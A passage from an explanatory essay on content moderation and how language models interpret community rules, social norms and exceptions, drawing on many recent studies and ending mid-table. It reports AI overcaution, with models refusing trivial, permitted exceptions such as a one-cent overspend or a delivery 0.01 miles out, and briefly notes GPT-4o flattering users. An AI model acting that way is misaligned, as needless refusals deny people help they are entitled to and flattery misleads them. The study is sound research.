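Violations may have dropped because some people stopped making threats, because some learned to phrase them in ways the classifier missed, or both. The researchers used Facebook's own interventions to count violations, so both changes would look much the same in their data.

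There is plenty of evidence that people change their wording to avoid filters. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) records players on the gaming platform Roblox who saw a filter mask a swear word and immediately sent it again with a letter missing or a phonetic spelling. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) sorts such tricks into types, with examples including "unalive" for dead, "seggsy" for sexy and "leg booty" for LGBT. These examples don't show how often people do this or how often it works.

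*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes a trade-off in respelling words, because heavier disguises are harder for software to detect but fewer readers can understand them. The paper focuses on malicious users, but people discussing suicide or their own sexuality would face the same choice. If enough of them adopt the same disguise, such as "unalive", the filter has helped create a new convention.

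### Communities that write their own rules

Platforms such as Reddit let communities add their own rules to the platform's. Leibmann, Weld and colleagues collected 67,545 unique rules from 5,225 Reddit communities, which together produce more than two-thirds of the site's content. *Let Community Rules Be Reflected in Online Content Moderation* (2024) follows earlier research in dividing norms into macro (applying everywhere), meso (shared by groups of communities) and micro (specific to one community). An insult about somebody's appearance breaks a norm in most places, but the Reddit community RoastMe exists for such insults.

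Communities with similar written rules can enforce them differently. On Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, *Federating Governance* (2026) finds that larger servers tend to have more rules, but that the mix of rules differs little between communities with different topics. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) used Reddit moderators' past removals to identify the expressions that led to them, and found that communities with seemingly shared norms enforced them quite differently. The studies cover different platforms, but together they suggest that a system given only the written rules would miss much of the variation between communities.

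Communities can also become rigid without AI. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) traces the rules of Reddit communities from 2011 to 2023 and finds that older communities kept the same type of rules for longer unbroken periods, a pattern it calls calcification. This may be partly because older communities have had more time to build up such periods. Still, a researcher who found stable rules after a platform installed a filter would need to check how stable they had been before.

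### Models that read the policy

An older classifier learns its standard during training, so a platform that changes its policy may need to collect thousands of new labels. A large language model can instead take the policy as input along with the post. Kath and colleagues explain that running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive, so platforms typically reserve it for borderline cases that cheaper classifiers handle badly. If so, the language model will decide the cases where local custom matters most.

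In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. The researchers labelled the posts themselves under Bluesky's policy, which is about 3,000 words long (Meta's is about 26,000). They judged 27 of 1,000 randomly chosen posts to be unsafe. Google's Gemini 3.5, given the full policy, found about 18 of these and wrongly flagged about 15 others. Bluesky's own system found only three but wrongly flagged none.

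The language model is clearly better at finding harmful posts, but it also wrongly flags more harmless ones. Between March and December 2025, the researchers collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts. At the same error rate, Gemini would have wrongly flagged roughly 17 million of them, though this estimate rests on about 15 posts. A platform could send flagged posts to a person instead of removing them.

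The models flagged far more posts than the researchers did when the policy gave only a short description of each type of harm. Adding specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and brought them closer to human judgment, so even an incomplete list of exceptions evidently helps.

### General rules and local rules

Bluesky's policy applies to the whole network, whereas Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *PluRule*, tested whether models could apply the rules of particular communities. They collected 13,371 Reddit comments that moderators had publicly cited for breaking a rule, across 1,989 communities and nine languages. They paired each one with a comment from the same discussion that no moderator had objected to. A model had to choose which of the community's rules a comment broke, if any. A model that always answered "none" would be right half the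 time.

GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, was right about 58% of the time. It scored 69% on rules about civility and 63% on rules about self-promotion, but only 44% on relevance and 43% on low-effort comments. In a discussion about a Santa Monica hotel, a commenter told an opponent "You must work for Dell" and called someone else a rude name. The moderators had applied the community's rule against accusing opponents of being paid shills, but GPT-5.2 chose the general rule about respecting others.

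Kachwala and colleagues suggest that models may have learned universal standards in training. The Santa Monica answer fits this, although a moderator might reasonably have chosen either rule. The wider pattern is less certain, because there was only a weak statistical link between how common a type of rule was and how well models applied it. The benchmark also has flaws that limit any model's score. Some comments labelled acceptable may be violations that moderators missed, and the rules date from 2025 although the comments are from 2023 or earlier. Newer models may do better.

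### Adding past decisions

Moderators also learn from earlier cases, and a model can do something similar. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two systems, Jev and Laya, which read ordinary text but return a choice or a probability instead of a written answer. The systems received either the written rules alone or the rules plus the five most similar past comments and the decisions on them. For Reddit, these past comments came from the same community. The list of possible answers was the same in both conditions. The table gives the percentage of comments for which each system chose exactly the right rule, or correctly chose none.

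| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and past decisions | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| PluRule's test set, all communities | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Jev gained 12.35, 5.20 and 22.20 percentage points. The gains suggest that past decisions contain information the written rules leave out, as expected if moderators follow norms they have never put into words. The smallest gain came in the test that covered every community. Many of those communities had few past decisions to draw on, and a new one would have none.

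Examples do not always help. They barely changed Laya's accuracy on Reddit, and they made it worse in a separate test on offensive tweets. Mazzoni and Failla also warn that relying on past decisions may reproduce the bias and inconsistency in them. If moderators used to remove posts in African American English too readily, a system that follows their precedents will keep doing so.

### Several rules at once, and rules that change

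*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) introduced two tests of content moderation under harder conditions. The first used 1,400 texts, many of which broke several rules at once. Models found the common violations, such as insults, but often missed rarer ones in the same text. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 when every violation counted equally, but 0.54 when every type of violation counted equally, which gave rare types more weight.

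In the second test, models applied four sets of rules to the same 2,000 texts. The rules for shopping reviews banned all insults, while those for an esports chat allowed most insults and banned only a few kinds of abuse. GPT-4.1 was right 72% of the time when it flagged a text under the shopping rules, but only 51% of the time under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues conclude that models react to offensive-sounding words even when the rules permit them.

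That may be so, but this measure would fall anyway when rules become more permissive. Suppose a model always catches 80% of forbidden comments and wrongly flags 10% of permitted ones. If 40% of comments are forbidden, 84% of its flags will be right. If only 15% are forbidden, 59% will be right, although the model is no worse at telling forbidden comments from permitted ones. The errors still harm people in the permissive community, because a larger share of the comments they lose will be ones their own rules allow. The models date from 2025. A panel of three language models supplied most of the answers counted as correct, and people decided the cases on which all three disagreed.

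### Judges are more lenient with the whole rulebook

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that a rule's effect also depends on the rules around it. They gave six language models 500 exchanges between users and AI systems, along with a simplified list of 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave. Each model judged every rule both on its own and as part of the full list, where it had to give a verdict on each rule. The researchers repeated every judgment five times.

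Depending on the model, verdicts on 65% to 79% of the rules differed significantly between seeing the rule alone and seeing the whole list. In nearly all of these cases, models found fewer violations when they saw the whole list. In one exchange, an AI system told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule about regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no violation when it saw the full list.

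Liao and colleagues also compared each model's verdict on the whole rulebook with its verdicts on the separate rules. The two conflicted in roughly 10–30% of exchanges when the rulebook had two rules and 40–80% when it had all 57. Part of this increase arises because errors accumulate as rules are added. A model that wrongly reports a violation in 2% of single-rule judgments has a 68% chance of reporting at least one across 57 separate judgments. This accumulation cannot explain the shift in verdicts on individual rules, so that shift is the stronger result.

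Leniency is not necessarily a mistake. Lawyers also read a clause in light of the rest of a statute, and Majumdar and colleagues found that a fuller policy brought models closer to human judgment. Many of the largest shifts concerned style, such as being concise or warm, but some concerned rules that OpenAI ranks among its most important, including one about preventing imminent harm.

The experiment used AI replies, not social media posts, so the size of the effect may differ in moderation. If the effect carries over, a platform could make its policy stricter without changing the published text by having a model check one rule at a time, much as it could by adjusting a cutoff.

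### A flexible policy or a single reading?

Language models could make moderation more flexible, because a platform can revise a written policy in an afternoon and every community could supply its own. *Asking for It* presents a system that reads all of a community's rules and can work with communities and rules that were not in its training data. The gains from detailed policies and past decisions also suggest that moderation could become more flexible.

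The opposite worry is that many platforms will use the same model, which will interpret all their policies in the same way. PluRule gives this some support, as does *Decoding the Rule Book*, which finds that language models struggle with community rules beyond incivility and hate speech. Llama Guard, which Meta trained to detect its own list of harms, is a stronger example. When Majumdar and colleagues gave it Bluesky's policy instead, it found half of the unsafe posts in the random sample, and only 16% of its flags were right. The general-purpose model that Meta had built it from found 83%, and 30% of its flags were right. Training a model to enforce one set of definitions had apparently made it worse at applying another.

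However, different models apply the same policy differently. Majumdar and colleagues gave one policy to two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. Their labels usually matched, but Gemma often labelled a post rude where Qwen labelled it safe. When two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements, they agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases. Platforms are therefore more likely to apply a policy uniformly if most of them use the same model.

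Written policies make filters easier to change, but a policy by itself doesn't make a filter match a community's own standard. Current evidence suggests that the filter gets closer if the community can also supply a good record of past decisions. This evidence comes from benchmarks. None of the studies followed a community before and after it adopted a language model, so they cannot show whether its range of acceptable speech became narrower or wider.

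### What an appeal rate measures

Users ask for exceptions mainly through appeals, but the reversal rates in platforms' transparency reports are easy to misread as a measure of flexibility. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 comments, 160 of them wrongly. If users appeal 50 of the removals and win 30, the platform can report that it reversed 60% of appeals or 3% of removals, though the true error rate is 16%. People who never learn that a platform hid their comment cannot appeal, and others respell a word and post again instead of appealing.

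An independent review of removals avoids this problem. Majumdar and colleagues examined 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled and agreed that 83.7% were unsafe. They would have left the rest, about one in six, alone. This is not Bluesky's overall error rate, because the sample included equal numbers of posts from nine types of label. The reviewers were also not professional moderators.

Benchmarks provide little information about appeals. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), which draws on the policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok, deliberately excludes appeals procedures. Yet language models are starting to be used in appeals too. Kath and colleagues describe systems that summarise the evidence for human reviewers and draft explanations of decisions. If the model that removed a post also writes the summary, it may bias the reviewer towards the original decision. The platform would then reverse fewer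 decisions even if the filter made as many mistakes as before.

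## Comparing human and machine judgments of rule-breaking

People tend to be more lenient when asked "Does this comment break our rule against obscenity?" than when asked "Is this comment obscene?" A filter trained on answers to the second question will therefore be too strict. A large language model can read the rule itself, so it need not have this problem, but researchers have found other ways in which language models are stricter than people.

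### Facts and violations

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, measured the difference with four invented codes, each of which prohibited three features.

| Code | Prohibited features |
|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
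| Dogs in an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Comments in an online forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each code and recruited labellers in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Twenty people judged each item in each condition. In the factual condition, people did not see the rule and only marked which of the three features were present. The researchers counted a violation if a person marked at least one. In the other condition, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict. The rules mention only the three features, so logically the two procedures should give the same result.

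The factual answers produced more violations under every code. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Balagopalan and colleagues also report gaps of about 10 to 20 points when direction is ignored. These are harder to interpret because small groups differ by chance. If a fifth of all people would call an outfit a violation, two random groups of 20 will differ by about 10 points on average even if both answer the same question.

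The gap was widest where people disagreed about the facts. For meals, the two procedures gave significantly different results on 38% of all items and 63% of the contentious ones. For comments, the results differed significantly on only 3.5% of all items. The researchers chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gap would probably be smaller for the outfits people wear to school on an ordinary day.

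### One outfit, judged twice

Suppose a photograph shows somebody in a sleeveless top and a skirt that ends just above the knee. Twenty people answer the factual questions. Seven mark high skin exposure, eight mark a short skirt, and nobody marks text or images. Four people mark both features, so 11 mark at least one, which gives the outfit a violation score of 55%. Twenty other people read the dress code and look at the same photograph. Eight say the outfit breaks the code, which gives a score of 40%. If the school warns everyone whose outfit scores above 50%, it will warn this person if it uses the factual answers but not if it uses the direct verdicts.

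In this invented case, the outfit counts as a violation under the factual answers even though no majority marked any single feature, because combining three answers gives each labeller three chances to report a violation. But this cannot explain the whole gap in the experiment, since people in the factual condition also marked 11 of the 12 individual features more often than people who had read the rule.

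Another possible explanation is that people who read a dress code picture an office, where bare shoulders look more conspicuous than at a party. To test the effect of context, the researchers told a third group what the features were for, such as deciding whether clothes suited an office or school. This group's answers still differed significantly from the direct verdicts under all four codes. For meals and dogs, the added context made no significant difference to the factual answers. For comments, it increased the share of items with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%.

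Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer could harm somebody. Wrongly accusing someone of breaking a rule by wearing a skirt is worse than misdescribing the skirt, which does little harm. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the pattern, since a labeller who worries about false accusations will be most lenient in close cases.

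### What older models learned from the labels

The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and compared the results with people's direct verdicts. Under all four codes, the models trained on factual labels wrongly reported more violations than those trained on direct verdicts. They also lost about as much accuracy as they would have from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. For comments, using a larger model improved accuracy by about 2% and training on direct verdicts improved it by 5.5%, though the results varied a lot between training runs.

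These classifiers, ResNet-50 and ALBERT, are now outdated, and their error rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the same mistake could recur. Because checklists are easy to audit, a school might ask a modern language model to fill in a checklist of features and then use a few lines of ordinary code to reach the verdict. If the model fills in the checklist as people do, the verdicts will be stricter than those people would give if asked directly whether the rule was broken. Asking the model for a verdict avoids this problem only if it has learned that people are more lenient with verdicts than with descriptions. Researchers could test this by asking a current model both questions about the same photographs. Most research on language models has instead tested how well they know norms, how they interpret rules and how they treat breaches.

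### Predicting what people find appropriate

Language models are good at predicting everyday social norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or eating in church, made by combining 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 settings. The models had to predict the average rating Americans gave each scenario, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The ratings came from 555 people, who each judged 50 scenarios.

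GPT-4.5's ratings differed from the group's average by a mean of 0.68 points, less than those of any of the 555 participants. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each beat at least 96% of them. The comparison favours the models because people gave their own ratings rather than guessing the average. Somebody who sees nothing wrong with chewing gum in class, and knows that most people disagree, would count as inaccurate for answering honestly. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they take the shared norm to be, but they agree that future research should give people and models the same task.

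Different models tended to make the same mistakes. People gave reading in church about 6.5 points, presumably because they thought of hymns and prayers, while GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema too harshly, predicting between 1 and 2 points when people gave it 4. Mumbling is usually rude, but in a cinema it is the considerate way to talk. People recognise such exceptions without having a rule for them. An organisation that switched to another company's model might find that it missed many of the same exceptions.

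### The wording of a rule and its purpose

In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (2025), Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan tested whether language models apply rules as people do, using stories in which a rule's wording and purpose conflict. For example, a restaurant might ban dogs so that noisy pets don't disturb its customers. A guest with a quiet guide dog would break the wording of the rule but not its purpose, while a guest with a squawking parrot would disturb customers even though the rule doesn't mention birds. The study is evidence against the view that models follow only the letter of a rule.

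In the first experiment, a rule's wording and its purpose affected the verdicts of 115 people and all four models. The researchers also wrote new stories after the models' training data had been collected, to check that the models were not repeating published results. People gave slightly less weight to the wording in the new stories, which the researchers had not expected, and every model shifted in the same direction. In a second experiment with smaller, newer models, a model's average verdicts typically correlated with people's at about 0.9.

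Model and human judgments can correlate highly and still differ in strictness. In another experiment, Claude 3 Opus said that a character had broken the rule in 89–98% of cases that violated only its wording, but in 18–24% of cases that violated only its purpose. For Gemini Pro 1.5, the figures were 54–70% and 46–49%. The published estimates for people imply a gap between the two kinds of case of roughly 9 percentage points when they had to answer within four seconds, and 42 points when they had to wait 15 seconds. Claude 3 Opus therefore relied on the wording much more than people did, while Gemini relied on it less than people who had time to think.

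Nunes and colleagues also tested models released by early July 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A rule's wording and purpose both still affected the models' judgments. Letting the models reason for longer made little difference to most of them, although Claude Sonnet 5's reliance on the wording fell by about an eighth between the lowest and highest reasoning settings. The experiment did not test whether the newer models were stricter than people.

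All these experiments asked whether somebody had broken a rule. Knowing a rule, or even recognising a breach of it, is different from knowing when people let the breach pass. A waiter, for example, can agree that a guide dog breaks the rule against dogs and still show its owner to a table.

### Flour for one cent too much

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, asked 303 Americans and 13 language models whether they would make an exception to a policy. In one scenario, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has said not to pay more than $10, and the shop charges $10.01. Over 92% of people would buy the flour. In another, a shirt company accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer's shirt was torn when it arrived. About 73% of people would accept the return. The models usually refused in both cases.

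People also considered the size of the breach. About 91% refused a delivery 15 miles outside a company's delivery area, but only about 40% refused one 0.01 miles outside. Most models refused almost regardless of distance. Across ten scenarios with six levels of severity each, OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations. Anthropic's did so in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

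Asking the models to reason within an ethical theory barely helped. When the researchers told GPT-4o to judge the flour purchase by its consequences, it still refused, on the grounds that the friend might be upset about the extra cent. Training the models further on people's answers worked much better. The table shows the average difference between each model's refusal rate and people's, in percentage points.

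| Model | Before extra training | Trained on yes-or-no answers | Trained on answers with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 |

The figures for GPT-4o come from different sets of scenarios, so they are only roughly comparable. The improvement also carried over to scenarios outside the extra training, where the average difference was 23.6 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for Gemini. Inflexibility therefore seems to depend on how developers train a model. An organisation that wants a model to make exceptions can teach it to, but would need records of exceptions its own staff have made, preferably with the reasons for them.

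The experiment probably exaggerates how flexible people are at work. The participants risked nothing by being generous, whereas a shop assistant whose manager checks every refund might refuse one for the torn shirt. The experiment may also make the models look more rigid than they would be in use, because they had to answer yes or no, while an AI shopping assistant could ask the friend about the extra cent. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strictness is sometimes desirable, such as when an exception would have serious legal consequences.

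### Sympathy in the courtroom

Judges have more experience than shoppers in applying rules to awkward cases, but they also depart from the rules more than language models do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that earlier researchers had run with 31 US federal judges, a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Sympathy had influenced the judges, at least at the margins.

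University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on a 2026 lecture in which Posner described another experiment, where human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner doubted that this made the models better judges, because law students also apply rules rigidly, and he asked whether people would want law students to be judges.

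In the largest comparison, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Katz and Zamir analysed about 50,000 decisions from six experiments comparing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice, while people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but still much more rigid than people.

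The models could depart from the letter of the law, but they did so wholesale when the instructions changed. A court or company using such a model could decide many hard cases by choosing a single sentence in the prompt, much as it could by choosing a cutoff. The people whose cases depend on that sentence may never see it.

The human pattern is not necessarily better. A judge who is lenient towards a sympathetic defendant may be harsher towards an equally guilty one with an unpleasant manner, and the Boston mortgage data showed how discretion can favour some groups over others. But strict consistency also has drawbacks when a rule applies to a case nobody foresaw.

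### When people expect nobody to step in

People who see a colleague take credit for somebody else's work may confront the colleague, gossip about them or do nothing. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examines what people expect in such cases. It introduces NormReact, a dataset of 450 norm-breaking scenarios with judgments from 871 American raters, at least three per scenario. The raters said how observers would react and how they should react, depending on whether the observers were close to the person who broke the norm, knew them slightly or were strangers.

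| Expected reaction | Family and close friends | Acquaintances and coworkers | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 22% | 38% | 60% |
| Confront the person directly | 35% | 12.5% | 8% |

The raters thus expected strangers to stay out of most incidents, even though they considered 78% of the scenarios socially inappropriate. Social norms often require strangers to do nothing, because a stranger who lectures somebody about their family life is also behaving badly.

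Rai and colleagues put the same questions to six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. The models predicted sanctions too often and inaction too rarely. Models with freely available weights made the largest errors, overestimating gossip among acquaintances by up to 66 percentage points. When the question changed from what observers would do to what they should do, the models switched from gossip to verbal confrontation, whereas people still preferred restraint.

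GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the inappropriateness and wrongness of the behaviour much as people did, but still predicted too much punishment. Claude 4.5 Opus underestimated both inappropriateness and wrongness. The excess punishment the models predicted therefore did not simply reflect harsher judgments of the behaviour. The closed models and one of the open ones correctly predicted more inaction among strangers than among people who knew the offender.

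The models also erred in different directions when they predicted whether strangers would feel emotions such as anger or contempt. When Claude predicted such a reaction, it was right 80% of the time, but it missed 27% of the cases in which people expected one. Llama 4 Scout missed only 4% of those cases, but it was right only 69% of the time when it predicted a reaction. A moderator who used Llama to anticipate a community's anger would expect it too often, while one who used Claude would sometimes overlook it.

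The human answers only show how people expect others to react. Rai and colleagues point out that people may overestimate how often others punish a breach, in which case the models exaggerate an existing mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot how the neighbours will react could conclude that the neighbours are less tolerant than they are. The landlords who misjudged one another's attitude to unmarried couples formed a similar false belief without software.

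### Paying to punish an unfair split

Economists can measure punishment with a third-party punishment game instead of asking people what they expect. One player divides money with another, and an observer can pay to punish the divider. The observer gains only the satisfaction of enforcing a norm of fairness.

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) ran such a game with 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and four language models. The divider split 30 points, keeping between 15 and 20. The observer had 10 points and could give up between 0 and 9, depending on the round, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Every observer played 60 rounds, each with a new pair of players. The researchers also created 1,017 simulated observers from each model by giving it the age, gender and personality scores of each human participant.

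The models punished more often than people did. Liu and colleagues report the difference as an odds ratio, which compares the models' odds of punishing (the chance of punishing divided by the chance of not punishing) with people's. If people punished in 30% of rounds, the ratios would imply the following rates for the models.

| Model | Odds ratio compared with people | Implied rate if people punished 30% of the time |
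|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 11.7 | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.8 | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.9 | 95% |

People punished more as the split became less equal, and they punished less as punishment became more expensive. The models punished much more as soon as the split changed from 15–15 to 16–14, and their punishment then stayed high. They also responded less to the cost than people did, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when it cost more. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, responded more to cost than the other models and were closer to human behaviour overall.

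Part of the difference comes from the experiment's design. Observers had to report their emotions before deciding, and a follow-up study showed that this step increased punishment. It had a larger effect on GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 than on people, so those models' odds ratios would probably be lower without it. The effect on o3-mini was about the same as on people, so its ratio of 11.7 is the most reliable of the three. The stakes also differed, since people could lose real money, though only a hundredth of a yuan per point, and the models could lose nothing.

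The sharp jump at 16–14 may be more important than the overall rate, because it resembles a cutoff that nobody set. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a task that involved no punishment. Language models and people ranked different standards of fairness in the same order. People's acceptance declined gradually across these standards, but the models almost always accepted envy-free divisions, in which nobody would prefer another person's share, and almost never accepted divisions that met only a weaker version of that standard.

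### Replacing many judges with one

Even a model that agreed with most people would remove some of the variation in how people apply rules. About 60% of DiSorbo and colleagues' participants would approve a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area. If different employees handle such orders, only some customers will get their delivery. A model would approve every such order if it always followed the majority, and refuse every one if it always followed the policy. Customers would get equal treatment either way, but only the refusals would turn the boundary into a strict rule.

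Language models' judgments varied less than people's in several of these experiments. In Nunes and colleagues' study, which used a seven-point scale, the standard deviation of answers averaged 1.16 for people, 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.57 for GPT-4o. The researchers had adjusted the models' randomness settings to match human variation as closely as possible, but most of the difference remained. Katz and Zamir also found much less variation among models than among people. They regard consistency as generally a virtue in decision-making, though one with drawbacks.

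A drop in variation is one sign of hardening, but these experiments cannot show that hardening has happened anywhere. Most participants were American internet users, they answered questions about short stories or played for tiny sums, and no model decided real refunds or court sentences. In practice, a company can send difficult cases to its staff, and customers can complain. If the company lets a model refuse every order outside the delivery area, it will have no record of how those orders would have turned out, just as a lender that refuses everyone below a cutoff has no record of who would have repaid.

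## Audits of what language models treat as normal

A language model can favour one custom over another without judging anybody. If a user asks for a road-trip playlist without stating any preferences, the model still has to pick songs. Researchers audit these defaults by giving the model the same request many times and comparing its answers with what people do.

### How 60% becomes nearly always

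Suppose 60% of people end a work email with "Thanks" and 40% with "Regards". A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would give "Thanks" a probability of 60%. But if the software always picks the most likely option, every email will end with "Thanks", even though the model's description of the practice is accurate.

A setting called temperature controls this choice. At a temperature of 1, the software picks each option in proportion to its probability. Lower temperatures make it pick the most probable option more often, so "Thanks" appears 69% of the time at 0.5 and 98% of the time at 0.1.

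Training can have the same effect, which users then find harder to reverse. After a model has learned from raw text, developers post-train it to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the standard formula, which rewards high ratings but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. At the optimum, the odds of one answer over another equal the original odds multiplied by e^(βΔ), where Δ is the gap between the answers' ratings and β is larger when the penalty is weaker.

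Suppose 60% of raters prefer the email ending in "Thanks". The usual method of turning comparisons into ratings puts that email about 0.41 above the other, and training multiplies the odds that the model writes it rather than the other by 1.5 to the power of β.

| β | Odds of "Thanks" over "Regards" | Share of emails ending in "Thanks" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no post-training) | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
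| 5 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 10 | 87 to 1 | 99% |

Real training only approximates this optimum, but it moves in the same direction. To get back to 60% from the last row, a user would have to raise the temperature to 11, which would turn the rest of the email into gibberish.

In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) asked 100 Americans how someone should travel from New York to Boston. About 60% chose the train, 21% a plane, 15% a car and 4% a bus. The researchers also asked six language models the same question 100 times each, and every answer was the train.

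The raters' slight majority may not reflect a considered preference. Raters tend to favour text that feels familiar, which researchers call typicality bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work that attributes part of the narrowing in models' writing to this bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) finds that standard training methods can also magnify small quirks in rating data. For example, the models that predict people's ratings score long answers and lists too highly.

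### Where the variety goes

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces the loss of variety through Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. It collects 16 answers to each prompt and measures how much they differ in meaning. The table shows the average change at each stage across 15 tasks, as a percentage of the original model's variety.

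| Version | Imitating example answers | Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Both versions went through the same three stages but learned from different data. Think lost most of its variety while imitating about 2.3 million worked answers, all from two other AI models, so its defaults came partly from those models. Versions that skipped the first two stages kept 93% of the variety.

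*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which imitation preserved variety and training on preferences destroyed it. Karouzos and colleagues' results complicate this earlier explanation. They suggest that the stage at which variety disappears depends on the data used at each stage, so no single method is responsible.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the drop remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted correct answers alone. But this does not excuse a loss of variety in conventions, because a convention such as "Regards" is not a mistake. Think's largest losses included a 78% drop on PRISM, a collection of prompts on contested topics. In fiction, both versions used a wider vocabulary than the original model but told more similar stories. An AI judge still preferred their stories to the original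 model's more than 97% of the time, so developers who looked only at quality would not notice the loss of variety.

Models from different companies can have different defaults. Gemma, a Google model, often names its fictional characters Elara, while other models often use Elias. Such habits become noticeable only across many stories.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers also influence defaults through written guidance. OpenAI's Model Spec has covered social norms since its first version in May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* listed respecting social norms as a way for the model to "reflect well on OpenAI". A later version, described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, set a warm, empathetic conversational style as the default and gave guidance on formatting.

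In the April 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) distinguished defaults that users must override explicitly from guidelines that context can override. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. The difference affects people with unusual customs. Under a guideline, the model could treat a note full of regional words as a sign that the writer wants to keep them, whereas under the stricter kind of default, the writer has to notice that the model replaced them and object.

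OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version adds a default on following relevant social norms and removes most of the detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that guidelines remain weak defaults that context can override.

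As written, the new version leaves more room for variation in style, but it removes only one source of uniformity. The training text and the raters' preferences still favour common patterns. A model also has to work out whose norms are relevant when the user has not said where they are.

OpenAI's specification is also an unreliable guide to what its models do. The company says its models do not yet fully reflect it. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, contrary to the specification. Finding out what a model treats as normal therefore requires testing the model.

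### Thirty everyday tasks

In August and September 2024, Arunasalam and colleagues gave people and models 30 everyday tasks, including the question about Boston. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all six. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | What people did | What models did |
|---|---|---|
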